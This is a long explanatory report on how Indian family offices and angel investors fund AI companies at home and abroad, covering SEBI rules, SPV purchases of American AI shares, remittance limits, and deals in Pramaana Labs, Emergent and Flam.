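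These schemes are open only to accredited investors, people or organisations that have proved they are rich enough to bear large losses. An individual or family trust can qualify, for example, with an income of ₹2 crore a year or with a net worth of ₹7.5 crore, half of it in financial assets. According to Legal 500's *SEBI’s Accredited Investor Framework 2026* (2026), India had 3,820 accredited investors at the end of July 2026. EY's playbook counts more than 19,000 Indians with over $30 million each, nearly all of whom should qualify, so most of the people this rule was meant to let in had not applied. On 5 November 2026, SEBI allowed fund managers to grant the status themselves, for three years at a time, as Daily Pioneer's *SEBI eases accredited investor rules, empowers fund managers* (2026) reported. This should make accreditation much more convenient.

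A co-investor must also sell when the fund sells. An industry working group told SEBI that some co-investors would rather choose when to sell, but SEBI kept the requirement. It protects the fund's other investors from a co-investor who leaves early.

News reports use "co-investment" more loosely than SEBI does. A family with no money in the lead fund can buy shares in the same round on terms it negotiates with the company, and SEBI's co-investment rules don't apply to it. The family then has more freedom over when to sell, but the fund has no obligations to it, and it may see only the research the fund chooses to share.

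### Investing alone

A family that invests alone does all the work itself or hires people to do it. It hears about companies from founders, business contacts and other families. According to EY, investment banks and brokerages now also bring deals directly to family offices.

Some offices have become much better at checking potential investments. Nag told NDTV Profit that fund managers who see little chance of becoming partners at their firms have moved to family offices, which can now choose and complete deals as a venture firm would. Such staff are expensive. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's 2026 survey of 333 family offices worldwide found that the average office cost $3 million a year to run, although 40% spent less than $1 million (Sharma, 2026, *AI ambitions rise as global family offices reassess risk and returns*). An office spending less than $1 million can't keep a team of engineers to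 test whether an AI product works as well as its founders claim. Jashank Pohani of the Artha Group, which began as a family office, told CNA that some founders seek out newer offices because those offices may check less, and gave the failed taxi company BluSmart as an example.

The family owns its shares directly and negotiates its own rights, such as information about the business or first refusal on new shares. Few offices ask for a board seat, according to NDTV Profit. In return, families often offer knowledge of an industry. Abhinav Sinha, co-founder of the sports app SportsSkill, told CNA that K.P. Balaraj's family office had been helpful partly because Balaraj was once a national tennis player.

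SEBI's fund rules exempt family trusts and holding companies, so a family that pools only its own money doesn't have to register as an AIF. It could put all of that money into one AI company. Once a family starts pooling other families' money to invest, it is usually running a fund. Artha made this change in 2019, after other family offices asked to join its deals.

### Angel funds and the angel tax

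Individual angels often invest alone too, but many join an angel fund, a type of alternative investment fund (AIF) in which each investor chooses which companies to back. The manager finds a company and offers it to the members, and those who put up money each own a share of that one investment.

SEBI's *Revised regulatory framework for Angel Funds under AIF Regulations* (2025) tightened some rules for these funds and loosened others. An angel fund that registered after 10 September 2025 can accept only accredited investors. Older funds had until 8 September 2026 to comply, but the day before, SEBI extended the deadline to 31 March 2027. Until then, they may offer deals to no more than 200 non-accredited investors. A fund can invest up to ₹25 crore in a company, including later rounds, and must hold its shares for a year, or six months if it sells to an outside buyer. It must also publish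 a fixed method for dividing each deal among interested investors, so the manager can't reserve the best deals for favoured investors.

An angel fund could have put at most ₹25 crore (about $2.6 million) into Emergent's $130 million round, or 2% of it. Angel funds are also small in total. SEBI counted 103 of them in March 2025, and together they had invested ₹4,439 crore since they began. By June 2026 the total had reached ₹5,610 crore, according to Mondaq's *India’s Venture Capital Reset*. That is an increase of only about $125 million in 15 months, across startups of every kind.

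Until 2024, India also had an "angel tax". When a private company sold shares for more than their fair market value, the government taxed the excess as the company's income. Suppose a startup sold shares for ₹10 crore and a tax officer decided they were worth ₹6 crore. At 30%, the company owed ₹1.2 crore on the ₹4 crore difference, although it had earned nothing. The company had to pay the tax, although Agarwal describes it as a tax on investors. Tax officers could easily dispute an AI startup's share price because it depends mostly on what the company might earn later.

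The tax discouraged startups from taking money directly from rich individuals. SEBI's rules for angel funds were partly a way around it, since companies that raised money from a registered angel fund got relief. Abolishing the tax therefore mainly helped people who invest outside funds. It doesn't seem to have caused a boom. Mondaq cites Tracxn figures showing that the number of Indian angel rounds fell from 1,495 in 2024 to 834 in 2025, the first full year after the government announced the repeal. Other things also changed that year, and the number might have fallen further if the tax had remained.

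### Why more families are investing

NDTV Profit reports that family offices' share of Indian venture deals was up to 10% in 2025, the highest since 2021, but doesn't say whether this is a share of the number of deals or of the money. It also cites a Bain report that found 70–75% of family offices' deals that year were under $10 million.

When advisers explain why more families are investing in AI, they often start with the cash those families have. Rahul Bhutoria, a director of the asset manager Valtrust, told NDTV Profit that many of the families behind these offices had sold shares in their own businesses when those businesses went public. This is certainly part of the explanation, but a family can invest that money in anything. EY's playbook suggests that family offices increasingly set aside 10–20% of their portfolios for private equity and venture capital. A family that received ₹100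 crore from a listing might therefore put ₹10–20 crore into private companies, only some of which would be AI startups.

Younger family members have also pushed for startups. EY writes that about 20% of India's rich are under 40, and that many heirs studied abroad and would rather invest in technology than run the old business. Sahil Anand of the venture firm Cedar Hill Capital told CNA that startups have become glamorous and people like to talk about owning part of a unicorn. This account is believable, and the Sattva family fits it well, but heirs take over gradually, so their influence can't explain much of a rise of nearly 50% in one year.

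The retreat of venture funds since 2021 explains why families now have a larger share of the deals better than it explains why they would invest more money. It left founders short of money and more willing to approach families, and Nag thinks some founders also prefer investors who don't push them to spend heavily for growth. But families retreated too, and by Varghese's figures they did so faster than other investors. Families also have fewer deals to join when venture funds make fewer.

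Dislike of fund fees is a similarly limited explanation, because fees affect whether a family invests directly or through a fund but probably have little effect on how much it invests in total. Nag says that families have tired of paying 2 and 20, and EY mentions their wish for lower "fee drag". Yet such fees are old, and families have still put more money into venture funds. Many seem to pay the fees partly to get invited to co-invest with the fund. Nag and Bhutoria also advise wealthy clients for a living, so they have some interest in describing direct investment as the future.

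In J.P. Morgan's survey, 65% of the family offices intended to prioritise AI, while 57% had no investments in venture capital or growth equity (shares in fast-growing private companies that are past the startup stage). At least 22% therefore planned to prioritise AI but had neither kind of investment, although most AI startups raise money in these ways. These offices may have meant shares in large listed companies such as chipmakers, or they may not have acted on their plans yet.

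The Swiss bank UBS surveyed 307 family offices in 2026 and also found a figure of about 65%, but for the share that already had some AI investment, Business Today reported. Most planned to keep or increase it despite worries about high prices. The head of a Hong Kong firm told UBS that family offices were "frightened of missing out" and were backing both American and Chinese AI. The offices UBS surveyed had an average net worth of $2.7 billion, compared with $1.6 billion in J.P. Morgan's survey. Both surveys covered about 30 countries or more, so the results are of little use for judging India in particular, where the typical office is much smaller.

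Interest in AI is still the most likely reason for the jump in 2026, because it is the only one of the five reasons that both is specific to AI and strengthened quickly. Some of the rise may have happened without families deciding to invest in AI. As more startups build their products on AI, a family that keeps backing the same kinds of companies will end up with more AI investments.

### The patient-capital argument

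A venture fund has to sell its shares by a fixed date so it can repay its investors. Rohan Paranjpey of Waterfield Advisors told NDTV Profit that funds typically last seven to ten years and that family offices are willing to hold investments longer. Neha Singh, co-founder of Tracxn, made a similar point to CNA. A company that needs ten years to develop a difficult technology might prefer an owner without a deadline. Families can also buy a fund's shares when the fund reaches the end of its term, so the company doesn't have to be sold or listed in a bad year.

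Patience is only a small advantage for most co-investors. SEBI makes a fund's investors sell their co-investment when the fund does, so they have the same deadline. A family outside the fund can keep its shares, but with a 1.5% stake it can't stop the bigger shareholders from selling the company. Patience helps most when the family leads the round or owns a large part of the business.

Families can also become impatient. Falguni Shah of PwC told CNA that the first difficulty is getting different generations and branches of a family to agree on how much risk to take and when they will need cash. In J.P. Morgan's survey, 41% of families that owned a business named internal conflict as a top risk, compared with 23% of the others. Of all the offices surveyed, 86% had no clear succession plan for their main decision-makers. An heir may not share a parent's interest in AI startups, and a family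 whose main business is in trouble may need its money back.

A fund protects its companies from some of this because its investors normally can't withdraw before the term ends. A family's money may stay committed longer in a seven-year fund than if the family invested it directly.

Many Indian families also seem to want their money back fairly soon. They have traditionally favoured companies that were about to list, because they could expect to sell their shares quickly. NDTV Profit reports that family offices with their own investment teams now want to put most of their startup money into more established companies and expect to get it back in five to seven years. An ordinary venture fund lasts at least that long.

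Advisers, founders and investors say that family offices hold startups for longer, but none of them gives figures for holding periods. The few dated cases are mixed. Balaraj's office invested in SportsSkill in 2024 and again in 2025, which is at least a sign of commitment. Artha set up its family office in 2012 and sold its stake in the hotel company Oyo four years later, so it held the shares for at most about four years as a family office. It made almost 200 times its money, however, and few investors would have turned down that return to hold on for longer. Tracxn's shareholding tables could test the claim properly, since comparing them year by year would show when each family and each fund stopped being a shareholder.

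## How Indian money reaches AI companies abroad

Indian families also invest in AI companies abroad, mostly American ones, but they rarely own the shares themselves. Most put money into a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or fund that pools several investors' money for one purchase. The SPV usually buys existing shares from an employee or an earlier investor (a secondary purchase), so the AI company receives none of the money. A few very large offices, such as Premji Invest, can buy shares directly.

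### Why families want American AI shares

In January 2026, Mint asked wealth managers, fund managers and family offices which foreign companies rich Indians were buying into. They named OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), xAI (Grok), the AI search company Perplexity, the robot maker Figure AI, and SpaceX. All six were private at the time.

SpaceX, which now includes xAI, listed in June at $135 a share. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI is still private. It delayed its listing over safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* suggests it could list as early as 2027.

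India has few companies that build AI models. Mint's *Anthropic IPO enthralls India's uber-rich, but where are the shares?* lists a handful, most of them at an early stage, and only Sarvam has a product for consumers. EY says families also invest overseas to avoid having all their money in one country and to manage currency risk. Yogesh Kalwani of the wealth manager InCred Wealth told Mint that weak returns in India over the past two years and the fear of missing the AI boom had pushed clients abroad.

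SpaceX's listing made Indian investors more eager. Mint's *SpaceX effect* puts their paper gains at 20 to 100 times their money, but the top of that range is hard to believe. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion at its listing, so a hundredfold gain would mean buying when the company was worth less than $18 billion. Even Peter Thiel's Founders Fund had made only a little over 80 times its money at the listing price, based on figures in The Indian Express' *In SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic IPOs, how a funding tap could open*. Viram Shah, whose company Vested Finance sells private investments to Indians, gave Mint the more ordinary example of two funds that bought SpaceX shares in 2025, at $45 and $50, and were up two to three times.

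### Why the companies turn small investors away

Gautami Gavankar, a president at Kotak Mahindra Bank, told Mint that a company like SpaceX won't add an individual to its list of shareholders without some workaround. A company with far more demand than shares to sell has little reason to take on another small shareholder for $200,000. The investor's size probably matters more than their nationality.

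Sellers also set high minimum investments. Kalwani said in January that blocks of existing shares in the most popular AI companies cost about $5–10 million, while joining a new funding round through an SPV took $50 million or more. By September, the minimums for different companies had diverged, according to *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026). A buyer could start with $500,000 to $1 million for OpenAI shares but needed at least $25 million for Anthropic shares. One broker estimated that demand for Anthropic shares was three to five times supply.

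When Anthropic listed, the international part of its offering included Britain, Japan and Canada but not India, so wealth managers told clients not to expect shares at the offer price. They suggested buying after the listing, or buying shares in Amazon and Alphabet, both big shareholders in Anthropic. Indian residents can now buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq without a special-purpose vehicle.

### How an SPV purchase works

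A fund manager or a specialist in secondary sales first finds someone, often an earlier investor, willing to sell a block of shares. In September, for example, some firms that held Anthropic shares were selling them in blocks of $20 million, $50 million or $100 million, an investor told Garfinkle.

The manager then sets up an SPV or pays an administrator to do it. Gavankar said the SPV is typically in the Cayman Islands, Mauritius or Delaware, because investors want a place where pooling their money adds no extra tax.

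Private banks and wealth advisers in India choose which deals to show their clients, explain the terms and connect investors to the SPV. Once enough money has arrived, the SPV pays the seller. The investors own part of the SPV, not shares in the AI company. Vested Finance describes its customers as limited partners in a fund that holds the shares indirectly.

According to Mint, individuals put in $150,000 to $500,000 each and family offices usually $1 million to $5 million. Gavankar said offices with money already abroad could invest up to $10–20 million. A special purpose vehicle (SPV) may have 15 to 20 investors, so 20 people with $250,000 each could buy a $5 million block.

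Mint estimated that resident Indians and Indians living abroad had pooled $80–100 million in AI-focused SPVs over three months. One deal can greatly change that total, since Gavankar had come across single raises of $50 million and $100 million from rich individuals and family offices.

Mint reported in June that a single cheque from a family office could easily reach $50–100 million. If that is right, either the market grew enormously in five months or the January estimate was too low. Individuals' investments had hardly changed, averaging $150,000 to $200,000 each. By then, Kalwani's firm had largely moved away from single-company deals and preferred funds that hold 10 to 15 companies.

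### What a second SPV costs

Sometimes an SPV invests through another SPV, and both charge fees. In the hypothetical example below, an investor puts in $200,000 and the shares triple in value. Each SPV charges an upfront fee of 5% of the money it receives and takes 20% of the profit at the end.

| | Shares held directly | One SPV | Two SPVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor pays | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
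| Entry fees | None | $10,000 | $19,500 |
| Money that buys shares | $200,000 | $190,000 | $180,500 |
| Value after the shares triple | $600,000 | $570,000 | $541,500 |
| Managers' share of the profit | None | $74,000 | $124,540 |
| Investor receives | $600,000 | $496,000 | $416,960 |
| **Investor's gain** | **$400,000** | **$296,000** | **$216,960** |

With two SPVs, the investor keeps little more than half of the gain, and the shares have to rise by about 12% before the investor makes any money.

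The terms investors are actually offered can be worse. The Information reported that a Miami firm, Sand Hill Road Technologies Fund, offered wealthy individuals SpaceX shares through two SPVs at a price 91% above what institutions were likely to pay. The firm also wanted 20% of any profit. If the shares had tripled from the institutions' price, an institution would have gained 200%, while Sand Hill's customers would have gained about 46% after the fee.

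### Indian limits on sending money abroad

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, lets each resident send up to $250,000 abroad per financial year (April to March) under its Liberalised Remittance Scheme (LRS). Investments count towards this limit, as do travel, gifts and school fees. Children have the same limit as adults, though a guardian must countersign, according to Financial Express' *Indians sent Rs 2.5 lakh crore abroad last year*.

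A family of four can therefore send $1 million a year, or ₹9.4 crore at ₹94 to the dollar. If it uses one year's limit in late March and the next year's in early April, it can send $2 million within days.

The family also needs cash for tax, because the bank collects 20% of whatever each person sends above ₹10 lakh (one million rupees), unless the money is for education or medical treatment. Someone who sends the full ₹2.35 crore pays ₹45 lakh, so the family of four pays ₹1.8 crore, or about $190,000, on top of the $1 million it sends. The family can later set this tax against its income tax.

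The limit makes some of the investment sizes Mint reports difficult for residents to reach. One person would need two years' allowance to invest $500,000, and a family of four would need five years' allowances to invest $5 million. A $50 million investment would take the yearly allowances of 200 people. The biggest investments must come from companies or from money already abroad.

Companies, partnerships and trusts can't use the LRS, as Business Standard's *Sending money abroad?* (2026) explains. Companies instead invest under the government's 2022 overseas investment rules. In principle, those rules let an Indian company commit up to four times its net worth to foreign businesses, so a family with a large operating company can invest far more through it than its members can personally. The rules gave ordinary family trusts no comparable route.

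Another option is GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat where funds operate in foreign currency. A family can put money into a fund there, which then invests overseas. The family deals with an Indian regulator, but an individual's payment into the zone still counts towards the $250,000 limit. VCCircle's *GIFT City offers unique avenues but tax efficiency a concern* (2026) reports that speakers at a family office conference in July liked the zone's clear rules and closeness to policymakers, but had doubts about its tax efficiency.

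The RBI may soon tighten the LRS. Residents sent $2.61 billion abroad for shares and debt in the first eight months of 2026, 86% more than a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *LRS remittances cross $20 billion in first eight months of 2026*. Mint's *RBI proposes ₹50 lakh LRS sub-limit explained* cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that the RBI has proposed a ₹50 lakh cap on some uses of the scheme, such as business travel and pilgrimages. An accountant told Mint that, by some accounts, overseas investments might also need the RBI's approval, which would affect SPV investors much more than the cap. The proposal had no start date.

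### Doubtful ownership

An SPV might not own the shares its investors think it owns. In a notice first published in February, while it was still private, Anthropic (2026) warned that it did not allow SPVs to acquire its stock. It said that any transfer without its board's approval was void and would give the buyer no shareholder rights. OpenAI (2025) requires its written consent for any direct or indirect transfer. It warned that it would not recognise an unauthorised sale and that what the buyer received would have no economic value.

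Some SPVs get around such restrictions by never buying the shares. They sign a contract with an approved shareholder, who keeps the shares and agrees to pass on the gains. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) describes these contracts as nearly impossible for a company to police. Axios also expected Anthropic to rarely enforce its restrictions, because legal fights could have delayed its listing.

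An SPV stake can still have value despite the warnings, because a company can approve an SPV. Menlo Ventures used one to invest in Anthropic's $750 million round in early 2024, according to a Forbes report that Mint cites. Sellers also kept offering SPV stakes after the warnings. Business Standard's *Anthropic backers offer up to $500 million in IPO shares* reported that, shortly before the listing, one seller was offering more than $1 billion of Anthropic stock through an SPV that supposedly owned the shares directly.

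An Indian investor will find it hard to tell a good SPV from a bad one. If the claim rests on a contract, the investor depends on a stranger to pay after the shares have risen. If the money passes through two SPVs, the investor also depends on both managers. Chief Investment Officer's *Family Office Demand for OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX Equity Rises* quotes a complaint about middlemen who offer access they don't have. One wealth manager told Mint in November that he was advising clients to avoid secondary purchases of Anthropic.

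### No control over the sale date

The manager decides when the SPV sells. In some single-company SPVs, an investor can sell their interest to someone else, but investors in a fund generally have to wait. Kalwani said in January that none of these investments had paid out in 2025.

Existing shareholders usually can't sell their shares for a set period after a company lists, known as a lock-up. The price can fall before they are able to sell. SpaceX's shares fell by a third in about a month, from a peak of $201.80 on 16 June to below $135 in mid-July (Khaleej Times, *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers*, 2026). Kalwani told Mint that only a small part of the locked-up stock would become available after SpaceX's first earnings report, with more to follow over 180 days.

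Lock-ups also kept Anthropic's early venture backers from selling their stakes when it listed during the autumn fall in AI shares, according to Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut*. Some employees could sell immediately.

According to Vested Finance, converting SPV units into listed shares is a taxable event under Indian law. An investor could therefore owe tax on a gain before selling any shares, and the share price might fall in the meantime.

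### What deal trackers miss

Whether Tracxn can count an Indian family's investment abroad depends on how the family made it:

| How the family invests | Name on record | Does it count towards a Tracxn total for Indian families? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys new shares directly | The family office | Yes |
| Joins a funding round through an SPV | The SPV or its manager | Only if the round also lists an Indian family office or angel |
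| Buys existing shares through an SPV | The SPV, or only the original shareholder | Almost never |
| Puts money into a foreign venture fund | The fund | Only if the round also lists an Indian family office or angel |

Shareholder lists would not identify the Indian investors, because Delaware companies don't publish them and even a complete list would give only the name of the special-purpose vehicle (SPV). Some SPVs have filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but Mint found that most such vehicles don't disclose their investors, and it couldn't link the ones it knew about to Indian clients.

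The RBI's figures have a different weakness, which is that they don't separate a resident's payment to an SPV from purchases of Apple shares or foreign bonds. Residents sent $2.65 billion abroad for shares and debt in the financial year to March 2026, or about $660 million a quarter. Mint's $80–100 million would be 12–15% of a quarter's total if all of it had gone through the LRS. The real share must be lower, because Mint's estimate includes investments by Indians living abroad.

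The money that trackers miss could be as much as families put into the rounds they count. At the pace Mint estimated, investors would put $320–400 million a year into these SPVs. That is less than the $760 million total of the counted rounds, but well above the roughly $76 million that families and angels would have contributed if they supplied a tenth of each round. The comparison is rough because the one-tenth share is invented, and Mint's estimate comes from interviews and mostly covers late 2025.

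A tracker of how much money AI companies raise can reasonably leave out secondary purchases, because the companies receive none of that money. But the same total understates how much Indian families have invested in AI.

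## The main investors and the companies they backed

Bloomberg named Premji Invest, Claypond Capital and QED Innovation Labs as leaders of the push into AI, but Palepu gives 2026 deals only for Premji Invest and Claypond. They joined three rounds between them:

| | Pramaana Labs | Emergent | Flam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of news (2026) | 17 June | 15 July | 15 September |
| Round total | $27 million (seed) | $130 million (series C) | $40 million (series B) |
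| Lead investor | Khosla Ventures | Creaegis | QED Investors |
| Family office | Premji Invest | Claypond Capital (co-lead) | Claypond Capital |
| Other investors | Accel, BoldCap, Nexus Venture Partners, Unbound | Sentinel Global (co-lead), Khosla Ventures, SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Lightspeed, Y Combinator | RTP Global, Dovetail, Martin Chavez, Olivier Pomel, Venky Harinarayan, Shah Rukh Khan |
| Valuation | Undisclosed | $1.5 billion | Undisclosed |
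| Family office's cheque | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The investor lists come from SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) and from the announcements by Emergent and Flam (2026).

The sizes of the individual cheques are undisclosed, but the investor lists allow a rough upper limit on what the family offices paid. The lead investor usually pays the most. If neither family office paid more than the lead in any of these rounds, its cheque was at most half of the round total. The limits are therefore $13.5 million for Pramaana, $65 million for Emergent and $20 million for Flam, or $98.5 million of the $197 million. The real sum is probably much lower, because at least four other investors also paid into each round.

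### Premji Invest

In April 2024, a senior executive at Premji Invest said the firm would put more money into AI companies and was refining its own AI tools for investing, Mint reported.

Palepu picks four companies from Tracxn's record of the office's portfolio. Databricks sells software for storing and analysing company data, Canva makes design software, and Writer sells generative AI to businesses. Spotdraft, the only one with Indian roots, makes software for drafting and managing contracts. Palepu gives no dates or amounts for these investments, so readers can't tell how much of the office's $10 billion is in AI. Canva is also a doubtful example of an AI investment, since it was a large design company before it added generative AI.

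Pramaana is a tiny investment for Premji Invest. Even if the office put in half of the $27 million, that would be about 0.14% of its $10 billion, or roughly a tenth of the amount for one deal under Jai Rupani's rule of thumb. Premji Invest may have wanted to get to know the company before its later, larger rounds.

### How Pramaana Labs checks an answer

Three graduates of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras started Pramaana in 2025. One had led moderation at Google Maps, another had worked on an AI assistant at Glean, and the third was a research engineer at Google DeepMind.

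Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write convincing answers that are wrong. Pramaana is trying to fix this with software that checks whether an answer follows from the written rules of a field, such as tax law, and withholds the answer if it can't prove that it does.

Pramaana first rewrites the rules in Lean, a formal language that mathematicians use to write proofs a computer can check. A language model still handles the user's question in plain words. The system then restates the matter as a formal claim and passes it to a proof engine, which returns either a proof or the rule that the answer breaks.

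Suppose a tax credit goes to parents who earn less than $50,000 and have a child under 17. A mother who earns $42,000 and has a 16-year-old asks whether she qualifies. She meets both conditions, so the engine can prove that she does. If the child were 17, the proof would fail and the system would identify the age rule as the reason.

The proof covers only the step from the formal rules to the answer. Someone still has to translate the law into code correctly, and the system has to translate the question. If it records the child's age as 16 when the mother wrote 17, it will produce a valid proof of the wrong answer. Many laws also depend on words like "reasonable", which are hard to turn into code.

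Ranjan Rajagopalan, Pramaana Labs' chief executive, promised "a 100% trustable experience" in a statement that appears in The Tech Portal's *AI research startup Pramaana Labs secures $27Mn in seed funding* (2026). That promise is too strong. Pramaana also told SiliconANGLE that it had yet to produce a confidently wrong verified answer, but this means little unless we know how many answers it had produced and who checked them.

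Both parts of Pramaana's method have worked elsewhere. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for competition mathematics, and France's Catala project turned parts of the country's tax and benefit rules into code. Pramaana must combine the two in fields where mistakes are expensive. It has hired experts to oversee each field, and Danny Werfel, a former head of the US Internal Revenue Service, advises on tax.

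Premji Invest and the other investors put $27 million into the company's seed round. According to The Tech Portal, seed rounds of that size are uncommon even in the AI boom. The company will use the money to train its models and hire engineers and experts. SiliconANGLE does not give its revenue.

### Claypond Capital

Ranjan Pai, a doctor, chairs the Manipal Group, a hospital and education business. His family office, Claypond, had a bigger role in Emergent's round than family offices usually have. Axios (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Emergent emerges as the latest AI unicorn after raising $130M in funding* (2026) name Claypond as joint leader with Creaegis. Emergent's announcement ranks it slightly lower, as a co-lead alongside Sentinel Global. Lead investors normally negotiate the price that the others accept, so Claypond probably had some say in the $1.5 billion valuation.

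If that valuation includes the new money, investors in the round bought about 8.7% of Emergent in total. Claypond would have bought at most 4.3%, based on the $65 million upper limit for its investment. In Flam's round, Claypond was one of seven investors that joined the lead investor.

### How Emergent turns instructions into software

Emergent sells a "vibe coding" service, in which the user types a description of the software they want into a chat window, as SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Emergent nabs $23M in funding* (2025) explains. AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) write the code, and other agents check it for mistakes. Emergent also tests the finished application, puts it online and monitors it. It keeps earlier versions, so users can undo a change that breaks something.

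A small car dealer in Germany used the service to build a website that handles sales, repairs and fleet management. SiliconANGLE reports that the site cost a few hundred dollars, compared with the roughly $20,000 that developers had quoted.

An AI checker gives weaker assurance than the proofs Pramaana is attempting, because it can miss the same mistake as the AI that wrote the code. This matters more for Emergent than for tools that programmers use. The company says 70% of its users have no coding experience, so most can't inspect the code themselves.

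Emergent's sales grew very quickly at first. The usual measure is annualised revenue, which typically means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve:

| Time | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | More than $50 million | About $300 million | About 6 |
| About February 2026 | $100 million | – | – |
| July 2026 | $120 million | $1.5 billion | 12.5 |

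The January figures come from SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Emergent triples valuation in $70M funding round* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business and a supplier to Emergent, reports that Emergent reached $100 million eight months after its launch, which would be around February. The July figure comes from *Indian AI coding startup Emergent becomes a unicorn with $130M Series C* (kamal, 2026).

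If these dates are right, annualised revenue doubled in about a month and then grew by 20% over the next five months. The valuation meanwhile rose fivefold. More than half of that increase came from investors paying a higher price for each dollar of revenue. The slowdown in revenue growth may be less sharp than it looks, because companies often publish revenue figures some time after reaching them.

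Annualised revenue also assumes that customers keep paying. If someone subscribes for a month, builds one application and cancels, multiplying that month's payment by twelve counts eleven payments they never make. Emergent had more than 200,000 paying customers in July, about 2% of the 8.5 million users AWS reported earlier. They would each be paying about $50 a month on average.

Emergent said the fivefold rise took four months, although almost six months passed between the news of the two rounds. The new investors may have agreed on the price in May.

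### What Flam produces

Flam makes interactive advertising and other content for large companies. Its customers include Google, Reliance and Hyundai, and Google has used it to promote Pixel phones and its Gemini AI models. The company sells three kinds of content:

- Flicks are videos in which the person, product or scene can change during playback.
- Airboards are 3D objects that appear through a phone's camera and respond to touch and voice, without an app.
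- Visual Agents are human-like characters that hold a conversation, much like a video call, and can carry out tasks.

Flam runs several AI models of its own. For a Visual Agent, one writes the reply, another voices it in the customer's language, and a third animates the face. Flam says the whole process takes less than two seconds. The model that writes the replies has 26 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) but uses only some of them for each word, which helps it answer quickly.

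Flam's finances are much less clear than Emergent's. Mint's *Flam raises $40 million in Series B led by QED Investors* reports that the founder, Shourya Agarwal, hopes to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue within 18 to 24 months but would not give the current figure. The latest accounts Tracxn has for Flam are for the year to March 2023, when revenue was ₹14.4 lakh, or less than $20,000.

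Kalinga TV's *Shah Rukh Khan Backs AI Startup Flam as It Raises $40 Million* puts Flam's growth at 70–80% a quarter. If this is revenue growth and the company expects to reach Agarwal's target by sustaining it for six to eight quarters, annual revenue is now roughly $1 million to $4 million. Few companies grow that fast for two years, so the target looks very ambitious.

Flam did not disclose its valuation. Tracxn's last figure was $32.3 million, less than the $40 million Flam has just raised. At that valuation, the new investors would own about 55% of the company, so they almost certainly agreed to a much higher one.

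### Kunal Shah and QED Innovation Labs

Kunal Shah founded Freecharge, which gave people discount coupons when they topped up their mobile phones, and sold it in 2015. Inside Retail's *How will Kunal Shah reshape WhatsApp’s payments ambitions?* puts the price at about $400 million, while Wagner and Phartiyal put it at about $450 million in *Meta's Cox sought Kunal Shah's advice on WhatsApp, then made him leader*. In 2018 he started Cred, which rewards people for paying their credit card bills on time.

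Meta put Shah in charge of WhatsApp in 2026. Palepu calls him its chief executive, but Wagner and Phartiyal give his title as global head, and Mark Zuckerberg called him "WhatsApp's next leader" in a statement that Outlook Business quotes. As part of the hiring, Meta invested $900 million in Cred for roughly 20% of the company. Shah kept his own stake of about 20%, which is therefore worth around $900 million on paper.

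QED Innovation Labs is much harder to document. Fundable's *QED Innovation Labs* describes it as a Mumbai venture firm founded in 2018 that has made six investments, none as the lead. They include CloudSEK, a cybersecurity company that uses AI, the ride-hailing company Rapido and the health company Gabit. Fundable doesn't mention Shah, but VCBacked's *Kunal Shah* lists Gabit among his personal investments, so different databases may record the same deal under his name and his firm's.

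Fundable also gives QED Innovation Labs the web address of QED Investors, an unrelated American firm that led Flam's round. Its managing partner is Nigel Morris, who co-founded the bank Capital One. QED Investors' *About Us* describes it as a specialist in financial technology, and Cooley's *QED Investors Closes Sixth Fund at $350 Million* (2020) places it in Alexandria, Virginia.

Anyone who confused the two firms would credit Shah with leading a $40 million AI round. There is no evidence that Bloomberg or Tracxn confused them. But Palepu names no AI investment by QED Innovation Labs, and little in Fundable's short list explains why he ranks the firm beside Premji Invest.

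Shah's AI investments are easier to find under his own name. VCBacked lists January 2026 funding rounds of $3 million for Arrowhead, whose AI makes and answers sales calls, and $5.3 million for Ringg, both Bengaluru companies. It also lists a $6.6 million round in October for Parallel Loop, a San Francisco company that builds AI software.

VCBacked adds up such amounts, which are round totals, and so greatly overstates Shah's own investment at $297.3 million in 100 companies.

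The six 2026 rounds at the top of VCBacked's list and among its Indian entries raised $22.2 million in total. Even if all six companies are AI companies and Tracxn counted each round in full, the rounds would make up only about 3% of the $760 million. VCBacked misses many of Shah's deals, since Wagner and Phartiyal credit him with more than 250. Still, he seems to stand out for the number of companies he backs rather than the amount he invests.

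Some of the investment associated with him comes from Cred, which has many other shareholders, rather than from his personal money. In April, Cred joined the venture firms Peak XV and Blume in a round of about $11 million for M, a consumer AI startup, according to Entrepreneur India's *Dunzo Co-founder Kabeer Biswas Raises USD 11 Mn for New AI Startup* (2026).

### Sarvam and Uniphore

Sarvam and Uniphore have each raised more in a single round than Pramaana, Emergent and Flam raised combined. Palepu names corporate investors in both companies but no family offices.

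Researchers Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in 2023. Its models handle several kinds of material, including speech, documents and computer code. Speech is an important market in India because many people find it easier to talk to a phone than to type. Infosys chairman Nandan Nilekani has argued that voice could do for public services what instant digital payments did for shopping, according to Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission startup Gnani raises $10 mn from Aavishkaar, Info Edge*.

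The reported size of Sarvam's fundraising has changed several times. In March 2026, Business Standard reported that the company was in talks to raise $250–300 million from Nvidia, Accel and HCLTech at a valuation of $1.2 billion. Other reports describe a $234 million round. In October, Palepu put the round at $345 million and the valuation at $1.5 billion.

The last two figures can both be right. Companies often complete a large round in stages, and Palepu's figure is for what Sarvam raised "this year", so it could combine $234 million from a first group of investors with $111 million from others who joined later. Palepu doesn't break down the total, so this is a guess, but it is more likely than a $111 million error.

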